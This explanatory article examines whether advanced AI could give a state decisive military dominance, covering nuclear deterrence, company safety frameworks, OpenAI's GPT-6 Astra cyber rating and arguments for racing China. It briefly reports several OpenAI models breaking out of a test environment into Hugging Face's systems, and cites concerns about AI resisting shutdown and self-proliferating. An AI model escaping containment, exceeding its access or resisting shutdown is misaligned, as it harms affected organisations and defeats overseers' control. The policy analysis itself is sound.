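# Advanced AI and military dominance: strategic capabilities, rival strategies and risks

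## What a decisive strategic advantage would be

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival. The term comes from the literature on artificial intelligence (AI), where it refers to the possibility that a state, a company or a smaller group could use the most capable AI systems to build weapons, break into enemy networks and speed up its own research until nobody else could resist. No country has ever held such a lead over the whole world, so the debate relies largely on theory and on analogies with older weapons, especially nuclear ones.

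Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, defined a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014) as enough technological and other advantages to achieve "complete world domination". He asked whether one AI project might get far enough ahead of the others to rule them. A project that used such a lead could create what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making body at the top that can block any threat to its supremacy.

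Later definitions differ in emphasis. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on the fears that an American lead might raise abroad, adds duration, requiring that the holder be able to get its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) emphasizes the military side and describes an advantage big enough "to effectively take over the world". Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this military form a decisive military advantage.

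All of these set a very high standard. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may require much more than the power to destroy. A state that can destroy every other country still can't give them orders if they can destroy it in return. The standard also changes over time, since a technology that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might bring its owner no closer to doing so today.

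History has no clear example of a decisive strategic advantage. In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter, participants discussed two possible cases. The first was the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men brought down states of millions. Others objected that the Spanish owed much of their success to disease and large numbers of local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his AI forecasts, replied that an AI bent on power would find local allies too. The second was the American monopoly on the atomic bomb after 1945. One participant thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities before the Soviet Union could respond. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a great deal of territory and most of its industry to the German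 army in 1941 and 1942. The United States never made the attempt, and its four-year monopoly had not given it control over the Soviet Union by the time the Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949.

### Three sizes of lead

People often use the same words for leads of very different sizes. The smallest is a better army. A country with one wins more battles, or wins them with fewer resources, while its rivals keep resisting and copying it. When Katzke and Futerman wrote, the dominant view in American politics was that the United States should keep a general technological edge over China, which would be a lead of about this size.

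*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two larger advantages. (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang the founder of the data company Scale AI.) "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries in everything short of nuclear war but leave nuclear deterrence intact. Examples include a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, and a new generation of drones. A "strategic monopoly" would upset the nuclear balance as well, so the fate of every other state would depend on the holder's will. This could happen, for instance, if the holder could find every hidden missile or shoot down whatever a rival launched.

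Only a strategic monopoly fully meets Bostrom's definition. Subnuclear dominance would still be an enormous advantage, because only nine states have nuclear weapons to fall back on.

### Frontier models, AGI and superintelligence

How much of this people believe depends on the kind of AI they have in mind. A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, so the models that count as frontier change as the technology improves. Officials also have trouble defining the term. Under a voluntary American framework for AI developers, three government bodies are to write a secret benchmark that decides which models qualify, according to heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*.

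Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, though people disagree about exactly where it begins. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked a US Senate subcommittee to imagine a company announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human ones, "at the touch of a button". Mitre, a vice president of RAND, an American research organization with long experience in nuclear strategy, asked what the government would do on the day of such an announcement.

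Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as a way of speeding up all future military innovation, rather than as a single new weapon. Katzke and Futerman also base their analysis on superintelligence, and argue that AGI is less likely to give a state a decisive advantage. A state might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, and if that took a long time, other states could keep up by doing the same.

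In Washington, "superintelligence" now has a second, much looser meaning. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on September 22, 2026, that the United States should replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". A week later he signed an executive order telling federal agencies to make the change in their letters, websites and reports. The text, which the Hindustan Times printed in full, gives the new term the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in American law, so it covers even a program that recommends films.

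The order changes no statute and binds no private company, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026), though it gave the president's science adviser until late November to propose a new legal definition. In late November Trump went further, writing publicly that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, would soon make the term mandatory, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency. People in the AI industry still use the term in its older sense, for systems more capable than humans at everything, according to The Week's *'Artificial' or 'super'?*. This difference matters when reading official documents. For example, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on the day of the order, deals with controls and audits for frontier models.

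### What nuclear retaliation prevents

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that a strategic monopoly is within anyone's reach. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making its expected cost unbearable to the attacker. A nuclear state can do this if it has a second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with devastating retaliation after absorbing it. When two hostile states both have one, whichever starts a large nuclear war destroys itself as well. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction, and FAI's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) dates its restraining effect on the great powers to the late 1950s. (FAI is the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.)

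To avoid retaliation, an attacker would need a counterforce strike, an attack meant to destroy the opponent's nuclear weapons before they can be used. The strike would have to destroy all of them before the opponent could launch on warning, which means firing back based on sensor data before the first warhead lands. The version of the article in the newsletter AI Frontiers stresses that this heavily favors the defender.

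Suppose a state has 300 missile launchers, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, three launchers would survive. The chance that none survives is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. Even with a 99 percent success rate against each launcher, the attacker would have about a 95 percent chance of facing at least one surviving launcher, whose missile may carry several warheads.

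Russia shows how this protection helps the poorer side. The American economy is several times the size of the Russian one on any common measure, and the United States spends far more on its armed forces. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States sent Ukraine weapons and imposed sanctions on Russia, but it kept its own troops out of the fighting because, as President Biden said openly, a direct clash between NATO and Russia would mean a third world war. The United States could use its wealth to hurt Russia in many ways, but not to force the Russian army to withdraw. Katzke and Futerman make the same point about China, which the United States might ultimately defeat in an all-out war but would not fight if it meant losing, say, one major American city.

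So nuclear weapons limit how far a state can be coerced, but they still allow a good deal of coercion short of that limit. A state with subnuclear dominance could do far more within the limit, and a strategic monopoly would remove it.

The ceiling depends partly on how much harm the victim will tolerate, though, so the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues looks simpler than reality is likely to be. A government that has just lost its power grid and banks to a cyberattack still has its missiles, and may decide its survival is at stake. The attacker could not know beforehand how much harm would provoke a nuclear response. Subnuclear dominance would probably be worth much less against Russia or China than against a country without nuclear weapons.

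### The security dilemma

The prospect of a decisive lead can set states against each other long before any of them has one. International relations scholars explain this with the security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950. No world government protects states, so each arms for its own safety. Its neighbors cannot be sure whether the new weapons are for defense or attack, so they arm as well, and everyone ends up less secure although nobody wanted a war. Hendrycks and colleagues see competition over AI in the same way, with states pursuing strength because they need to protect themselves and not necessarily because they want to dominate anyone.

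The dilemma is more dangerous the faster the advantage arrives. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) compares two cases. If AI brings gradual benefits, the state that is behind has little reason to attack, because war would harm it more than falling somewhat behind. If the benefits are abrupt and decisive, it must either strike while it still can or accept permanent inferiority. The United States reasoned along similar lines in the early 1960s, when it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program, as Hendrycks and colleagues recall.

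Frelinger and Mueller (2026), two RAND researchers, warn that an all-out race to AGI would pose serious risks to American security if states expected the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. The risk comes from that expectation, so it would exist even if AGI proved disappointing as a weapon.

### A wonder weapon or a slow shift in power

Instability of this kind is one of the five problems Mitre described to the senators in March 2025. AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" that gives its first owner a decisive edge. It might cause a "systemic shift" in the instruments of national power, so that some states gain on others. It might act as a "malicious mentor" that helps nonexperts make dangerous weapons. It might act on its own, pursue aims its designers never intended, and resist attempts to switch it off. The race to develop AGI might also cause the conflict that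 governments hoped to deter, because they act on beliefs about their rivals that can be wrong.

Most of the disagreement about decisive advantage involves the difference between a wonder weapon and a systemic shift. The advantage from a wonder weapon depends almost entirely on who gets it first. Mitre's example is a first cyber strike so thorough that the victim cannot retaliate with a cyberattack of its own. On its own, this example shows subnuclear dominance at most, because it describes the loss of the victim's ability to retaliate by cyberattack, not the loss of its missiles.

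A systemic shift rewards the state that adopts the technology best. Mitre draws on the history of military innovation, which suggests that adopting a new technology matters more than making the breakthrough. He has in mind broad changes, such as whether it gets easier to hide forces or to find them, and whether a few precise weapons beat many cheap ones. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) have since developed this idea in a RAND report. They add the contest between cyber offense and cyber defense, and conclude that the American military might have to change important parts of how it operates.

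Katzke and Futerman attach two conditions to a decisive military advantage. The jump in military capability has to be extremely fast or discontinuous, because a slower shift, though it can still end in a big lead, gives rivals time to start their own projects and keep up, or to see what is coming and interfere. The jump also has to undermine nuclear deterrence. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took part in the 2014 reading group, had come to a similar view about speed. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes could produce a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

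In a talk summarized by NSI (2025), a research company, Mitre emphasized that progress on one of the problems he identified may undermine progress on others. For example, in the video summary on RAND's website, he urged the government to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon". Such a search is sensible preparation, but it would also alarm a rival.

### Four positions

Experts disagree partly about what will happen. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by their forecasts. Some expect the first developer of superintelligence to overpower everyone else, some expect humanity to lose control of it, and some expect AI to take over much human work without upsetting the balance of power. Many experts hedge between these forecasts.

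There are four main positions on military superiority. Advocates of a race, including former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, believe that a decisive lead is coming and that the United States and its allies must reach it before an authoritarian rival does. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to deter any bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage the AI project behind it, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Katzke and Futerman want governments to agree on limits and verify them, because they think a race to superintelligence would endanger every state in it, including the winner. Skeptics think AI will change armies and economies without giving any one state a decisive lead over all the others.

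## How AI safety frameworks classify military and strategic capabilities

If a new AI model made a decisive military advantage possible, the developer's testers would probably be the first to see signs of it. Their tests depend on the company's frontier safety framework, which names dangerous abilities a model might have and commits the company to precautions if one appears. No major framework has a category for military superiority, but the frameworks cover several routes to it, mainly hacking, weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, because these are also dangerous for other reasons.

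### Two early lists

Early lists of dangerous AI abilities focused more on power than current frameworks do. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom identified six strategically relevant tasks: improving one's own intelligence, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He put military force under technology research because a system far better than people at inventing things could invent weapons. He included economic productivity because wealth buys influence. Bostrom was mostly thinking of an AI acting for itself, but the list applies equally to a government that owns such an AI.

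*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane and colleagues from several AI companies and universities, urged developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release. Its list of these abilities was longer, with nine entries: cyber-offense, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it) and self-proliferation (its ability to copy itself and survive outside its developer's control). Weapons acquisition included scientific discoveries that could lead to new kinds of weapons. Political strategy meant the planning an actor needs to gain and use political influence.

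When companies wrote their own frameworks, they kept hacking, weapons of mass destruction and AI research, and some kept manipulation, but they dropped strategy. A model that could plan military operations better than a general staff would cross no threshold in the frameworks below unless it was also good at something on their lists.

### What the frameworks cover

The first frameworks appeared in late 2023. They share an "if-then" structure, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The developer defines a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. If a model crosses it, the developer must decide whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough to release the model or, in some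 cases, to continue training it.

The table compares the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with the Forum's taxonomy and with the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. CBRN refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Framework | Risk categories | Example of a threshold | Exempts military use? |
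|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | AI progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months | No |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment | A model that can do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost | No |
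| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025, since rewritten) | CBRN; AI research; cyber under study, with no threshold | Substantial help to a moderately resourced state's CBRN program | No |
| Frontier Model Forum taxonomy (June 2025) | CBRN; advanced cyber; advanced autonomous behavior | None of its own | Not applicable |
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | CBRN; cyber offense; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Each developer sets its own | Yes, through the AI Act |

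Anthropic's threshold is unusual because the actor is a state, but the concern is a middling weapons program catching up rather than a great power pulling ahead. The Frontier Model Forum explains that developers focus on cases where AI could give poorly resourced actors abilities that only a few well-resourced ones used to have. The frameworks mostly use strong states as a benchmark for the capabilities terrorists might gain.

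The Forum also notes that governments broadly agree about the dangers on its list, which makes those dangers suited to the methods that engineers use in nuclear energy or aviation. Military superiority is different from a danger that everyone wants to prevent, such as a novice making a nerve agent, because those who favor a race hope that their own side will gain it.

The EU AI Act exempts AI systems that serve exclusively military, defense or national security purposes. It therefore covers a general-purpose model on the open market, but not a targeting system that an army builds on top of it. The company frameworks classify models by capability, regardless of the customer. But OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows trust in users as a safeguard. The company can argue that a deployment is safe because the people with access won't use the model to cause severe harm, and it could easily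 make that argument about a friendly army.

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. A decisive strategic advantage would easily count as irreversible, since its holder could stop everyone else from undoing it. The requirement that the harm be measurable would be much harder to meet. The advantage might also not count as severe. OpenAI calls harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and a state whose lead made its rivals give in without a fight might do neither.

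The 2025 revision also narrowed the list. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a secondary group of "research categories", which have no High or Critical thresholds, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It removed persuasion altogether, arguing that the problem needs society-wide solutions and doesn't meet the definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. The old Critical threshold for persuasion described content that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. A government with a model that can produce such content could try to influence another country's voters or military officers.

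The list of risk categories has stayed short. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* reported that when OpenAI promised outside evaluators more access to its models in September 2026, it gave them four: chemical, biological, cyber and self-improvement.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases an existing danger, while a Critical one creates a new kind of danger. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level.

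A model qualifies if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes Astra in terms close to the first criterion. It says that, with suitable tools and access, the model can discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing the individual steps. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeated this two days later, when the company released the model.

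OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before a model at the High level is released. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards that level requires. OpenAI had no Critical-level model when it wrote this rule in April 2025, and it expected to update the framework before it had one.

The model, Astra, arrived before the new rules. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI stopped any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The requirements included isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access, and better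 protection for the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to run a copy. OpenAI also planned to have government agencies and independent safety organizations test Astra's hacking ability before release.

OpenAI had a second reason to slow down, because in July several of its other models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On August 18, OpenAI cited both developments in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) as reasons to strengthen its safeguards during training. Constantin (2026) reported the same day, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20 percent.

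OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after the first warning. It had concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold. Here’s why it matters*. It restricted the model's hacking features and admitted that this would also keep some agencies and businesses from using them for defense, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. The Critical level led to a pause in some of the company's training, more monitoring and limits on access, but OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were good enough.

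The designation is little help in judging the balance between states. OpenAI's framework does list hacked military systems among the catastrophes a Critical model could cause. But whether such a model brings its owner close to subnuclear dominance also depends on whether it can reach military networks that have no connection to the internet, how quickly the victim could restore them, and whether the victim has a similar model. A test result that could matter a great deal if only one country had such a model could mean almost nothing if all its rivals had one too.

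OpenAI's remedy of limiting access also targets a different danger, misuse by criminals and terrorists. It does nothing to prevent a decisive lead and could even contribute to one, because a capability that a company shares only with its own government and a few partners might give them an edge they wouldn't have if everybody could buy it. OpenAI has since rated a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical and offered it to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. That is sensible if the worry is misuse, but the effect on the balance of power depends on who those customers are.

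### How a strategic threshold could be written

Jason Pruet and three colleagues at OpenAI considered these questions outside the framework in *AI and International Security*, the February 2026 paper that compared gradual and abrupt gains from AI. They interviewed senior figures in American national security and listed twelve technical uncertainties that AI developers could help to reduce, sorted by three ways AI could change relations between states.

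Three of the twelve questions concern military force and deterrence: when and how AI will speed up science that matters to armed forces, how far it will reduce the resources needed for cyber, chemical, biological and other threats, and what would let it surpass people at devising strategy and negotiating.

Another four questions concern the resources behind national power. Pruet and colleagues ask whether computing capacity will become a decisive resource, and how far a country's economic growth and military advantage will depend on its capacity for running models rather than training them. They also ask how much computing and research it takes to reach important thresholds, and how costs will change.

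The remaining five are about what states can know. AI might infer secrets from unprotected information, turn a mass of conflicting data into better options, shorten decision time, and predict or shape how people behave. It might also make important discoveries inside a data center where outsiders could see almost nothing.

Pruet and colleagues link the first two groups to the possibility of decisive advantage. Yet only one of the twelve questions, the one about cyber, chemical and biological threats, closely matches what OpenAI's framework measures.

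The paper's material could be used to define a strategic threshold, though the paper does not propose one. A military plan can include a trap, a move that looks attractive unless the opponent traces its consequences far enough. Suppose a trap becomes visible only eight decisions ahead. A commander whose AI reliably looks only six or seven decisions ahead will fall for it, while one whose AI looks eight ahead can avoid it. A side that can look eight decisions ahead can therefore set traps that a side limited to seven cannot avoid, even though its AI is only slightly better. A developer could test for this ability in war games by measuring how many decisions ahead a model still judges the consequences correctly.

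Evaluators still have to connect a model's test score to what a particular state could do with the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written by an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, offers a useful criterion, that a skill becomes a dangerous capability when it materially weakens a constraint on a believable path to harm. The evaluator has to specify the actor, because actors start with different amounts of money, expertise, equipment and authority. A model that explains uranium enrichment brings a novice without centrifuges or uranium no closer to a bomb, but it could help a state that already has trained scientists and a civilian nuclear industry.

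CSIS says an evaluation should establish six things: the harmful outcome; the actor and its existing resources; the bottleneck the model eases; the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise; the remaining human and physical obstacles; and any help the same capability gives defenders.

Pruet and colleagues use undersea sensing as an illustration. They imagine that AI speeds up progress in the field tenfold from 2030. The outcome to watch for would be one state becoming able to find another's missile submarines. The actor would be a navy that already tracks submarines, and the bottleneck would be picking out a faint signal from the noise of the ocean. The navy would still have to build the sensors and spread them over a huge area, which might take years. Meanwhile, the other side could use similar science to make its submarines harder to find.

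The definition of a strategic threshold probably has to include time, because states are most tempted to strike first when a rival's lead arrives too fast to counter. Let *a* be the time one state needs to turn a model's help into a working capability, and *r* the time its rival needs to notice and counter it. The threshold could then require that the capability would let its owner coerce the rival and that *a* is smaller than *r*.

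The quantity *a* depends on factories, budgets and armed forces, and *r* depends on the other side's spies and engineers, so neither is a property of the model. Pruet and colleagues suggest two national measurements that would help a little in estimating *a*: how much useful model output a country can produce at a given quality, and how long a government would take to redirect its computing capacity to national purposes in an emergency.

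### Should there be a separate category?

The best argument for a strategic category is that the existing ones can miss the danger entirely. A model might make an army much better at planning, hiding and finding things without helping terrorists, and no threshold would require its developer to tell anyone. Governments are also badly placed to find out for themselves. Pruet and colleagues compare this to the early Cold War, when strategists needed technical information from nuclear scientists before they could work out how deterrence and nonproliferation would function. AI companies now hold the equivalent information. They also observe that the abilities of frontier models have tended to improve together, so the first developer to cross one important threshold may cross many others at about the same time. Testing a few abilities separately could therefore understate the overall advance.

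Secrecy is the first practical obstacle. OpenAI has said that it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. It would need even more secret information to judge whether a model could defeat another country's air defenses or find its submarines, including weaknesses that the other country hides. It also could not easily publish the answer. If it announced that a model had crossed a strategic threshold, foreign governments would learn that the United States might soon be able to coerce them, and that belief could lead them to attack first.

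Whether a model meets a strategic threshold would also depend on what rivals abroad have. A model that gave its owner a decisive lead in March might give it no lead in September, after a rival released something similar. Cyber thresholds have this problem to a lesser degree, because a hospital is just as vulnerable whether one hostile group has the tool or five. Under a strategic threshold, a rival's progress would make the model look safer, so a company could relax its precautions because the race had become closer.

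Several AI developers want armed forces as customers. They would have a conflict of interest if they had to judge whether a model was too useful to the military, because a model that gives an army a decisive edge is also an attractive product to sell to it.

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, go further and argue that AI companies should not set such thresholds at all. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research organization that often criticizes the industry. They begin with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy engineers should estimate the risk and society, through its institutions, should decide how much to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people, about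 the level of risk people already accept in everyday life.

Engineers still work with numbers of this kind. At the strictest of the four standard levels for safety-critical equipment, a protective system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. The frontier frameworks contain no similar numbers. Khlaaf and West complain that companies promise to prevent "large-scale catastrophe" without saying what that means or how likely it may be. OpenAI's definition of Critical hacking ability has no number either, so the company's staff and leadership have to judge whether a model meets it.

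Khlaaf and West blame talk of an arms race with China for much of this. Once people accept that falling behind is the greatest danger, they can excuse almost any shortcut in testing. These shortcuts may weaken the military, because models that nobody has tested for a specific military job bring errors and security holes into the systems that use them.

The company frameworks give this objection some support. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change, conclude that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and remain more careful than the other developer. The Frontier Model Forum found that Google and Anthropic had related provisions as of 2025. It also warned of "risk creep", in which many models each add a little danger but none adds enough to cross a threshold. But a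 company that ignored its competitors could lose its place at the frontier to less careful ones without making anyone safer. OpenAI's conditions are a reasonable attempt to deal with that problem, although OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

Khlaaf and West treat many claims about the dangerous abilities of AI models as speculation, which has become hard to defend for hacking since the break-in at Hugging Face. Their point about who sets the thresholds is stronger. It applies especially to a strategic category, because that would put a company's own estimate of the arms race inside its safety rules.

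Dividing the work between developers and governments would probably be better. Developers can measure how far ahead a model plans, how much it speeds up research and how much it helps people with different levels of skill, but only governments have the classified information needed to judge what those results mean for the military balance. CSIS recommends a similar arrangement, in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, would work with the Departments of Defense and Energy, the national laboratories and independent experts. Together they would compare what novices, experts, organizations and states can do with and without a given model.

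OpenAI (2026) took a step toward public rules for the existing risks in May, when it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit the EU Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. A strategic assessment would be harder to make public. The government that carried it out would also have its own conflict of interest, because if it learned that a model could give it power over its rivals, it might well order the model for its own forces.

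## The case for reaching military superiority first

People who want their own side to reach military superiority first usually argue in four steps. Superintelligence is coming, perhaps within a few years. The first state to have it will be able to dominate all the others. That state must not be authoritarian. So the democracies have to build it first, and in practice "the democracies" mostly means the United States.

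The best-known version of this argument is *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He had worked at OpenAI on how to control AI systems more capable than people. According to the national security site Lawfare, he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the essay's forecast, so he stood to gain if people believed him.

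### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" (quoted in Amadori et al.). He expected AI systems to take over AI research soon afterwards and improve quickly from human level to superintelligence.

Amadori and colleagues report that people who expect dominance commonly believe the gap between the leader and everyone else could only grow from this point. This is plausible for the gap in ability, but the gap in time need not grow. A rival that follows the same path nine months later stays nine months behind, however fast progress becomes. Those nine months might still contain what used to be decades of progress, but the leader would have to use them before the rival caught up.

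Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much such a lead matters. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition, which he credits with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to make a century of military progress in less than a decade, and robot factories to build what they design in enormous numbers.

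The 1991 Gulf War is good evidence that better technology wins battles, but weaker evidence that it lets one country dominate another. The coalition had bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war began, Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years.

Aschenbrenner does not think nuclear weapons would protect the side that falls behind. He argues that better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every missile. In Hendrycks and colleagues' terms, he is predicting a strategic monopoly, not just subnuclear dominance. As a hint of what missile defense can do, he cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which defenders stopped about 99 percent of 300 missiles. But a defense that lets through even 1 percent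 of nuclear warheads may not be good enough.

The argument also depends on there being a dangerous rival. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought China was behind but could catch up. Its factories could already make chips good enough for AI, and in the previous decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It could steal what it lacked. He wrote that someone could explain the key ideas behind a leading model in an hour's phone call, and that security at American AI companies was so poor that spies would have little trouble. His most urgent advice was to lock down the companies, because a lead gives little advantage if a rival can easily copy the technology.

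Aschenbrenner fears an authoritarian victory mainly because it could be permanent. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order. Robots that obey one man completely would remove that check, and AI surveillance could find every dissenter, so a dictatorship with superintelligence might never end. Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the right values are and wants a world that can still discover and correct its mistakes, so his objection doesn't rest simply on American values being better. That is a thoughtful reason to fear a Chinese monopoly on power, but it also counts against an American one, unless American institutions would keep restraining a government that no longer had any rivals.

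### Winning, bargaining and buying time

Advocates of a lead disagree about what to do with it. Amadori and colleagues describe the most aggressive plan, in which the leader could use threats or force to shut down every other AI program and make its position permanent. Hardly anyone recommends this openly. Max Tegmark, a physicist and prominent critic of the race, writes in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that some people privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China", but this is an opponent's account of private conversations.

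Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants democracies to gain military superiority mainly for the bargaining power it would give them. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he sees no strong reason to expect AI to favor democracy or peace by itself, since it can help both sides of a conflict and is very useful for propaganda and surveillance. He proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies secures its supply of chips, builds AI quickly and denies its adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and would offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported its strategy, much as the United States offered peaceful nuclear technology under its Atoms for Peace program in the 1950s. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the same offer than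 by continuing to compete. Amodei hopes that this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

Aschenbrenner also argues that a larger lead would give the United States time to be cautious. With a lead of two months, it would have to rush through the most dangerous stage of AI development, but with two years it could stop for six months to check that its systems were under control, or use much of its computing power for safety research. He proposes that once an American victory is certain, the United States should offer China a deal. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of AI and stay out of China's internal affairs, and China would accept limits on dangerous AI.

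He doesn't want to negotiate those limits first because he thinks cheating would bring too large an advantage. The arms control treaties of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would have changed little. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, one secret project could defeat the purpose of a treaty.

Beijing would have reason to distrust the offers from Amodei and Aschenbrenner. Amodei wants the democracies to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries and to provide information and AI services that autocrats can't block, which the Chinese Communist Party would probably see as a plan to remove it from power. Aschenbrenner promises not to interfere, but even that would be hard to trust, because a state with a decisive strategic advantage could break the promise without consequences. Aschenbrenner himself warns that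 the incentives to strike first will be "tremendous", since rivals would have only a limited time to disable the leader's data centers.

Amodei has since put more weight on restraint. In a January 2026 essay covered by The Decoder, he argued that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. In September he called for the whole industry to slow down.

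### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In its November 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, asked lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" program to race to AGI. The Commission defined AGI to include systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which comes close to superintelligence. It proposed long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI its top priority rating, which requires suppliers to fill rated orders before others.

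The analogy is less encouraging than the Commission may have intended. The United States started the original Manhattan Project largely because it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. American investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was not close to building one, but the project continued.

### What the Pentagon means by dominance

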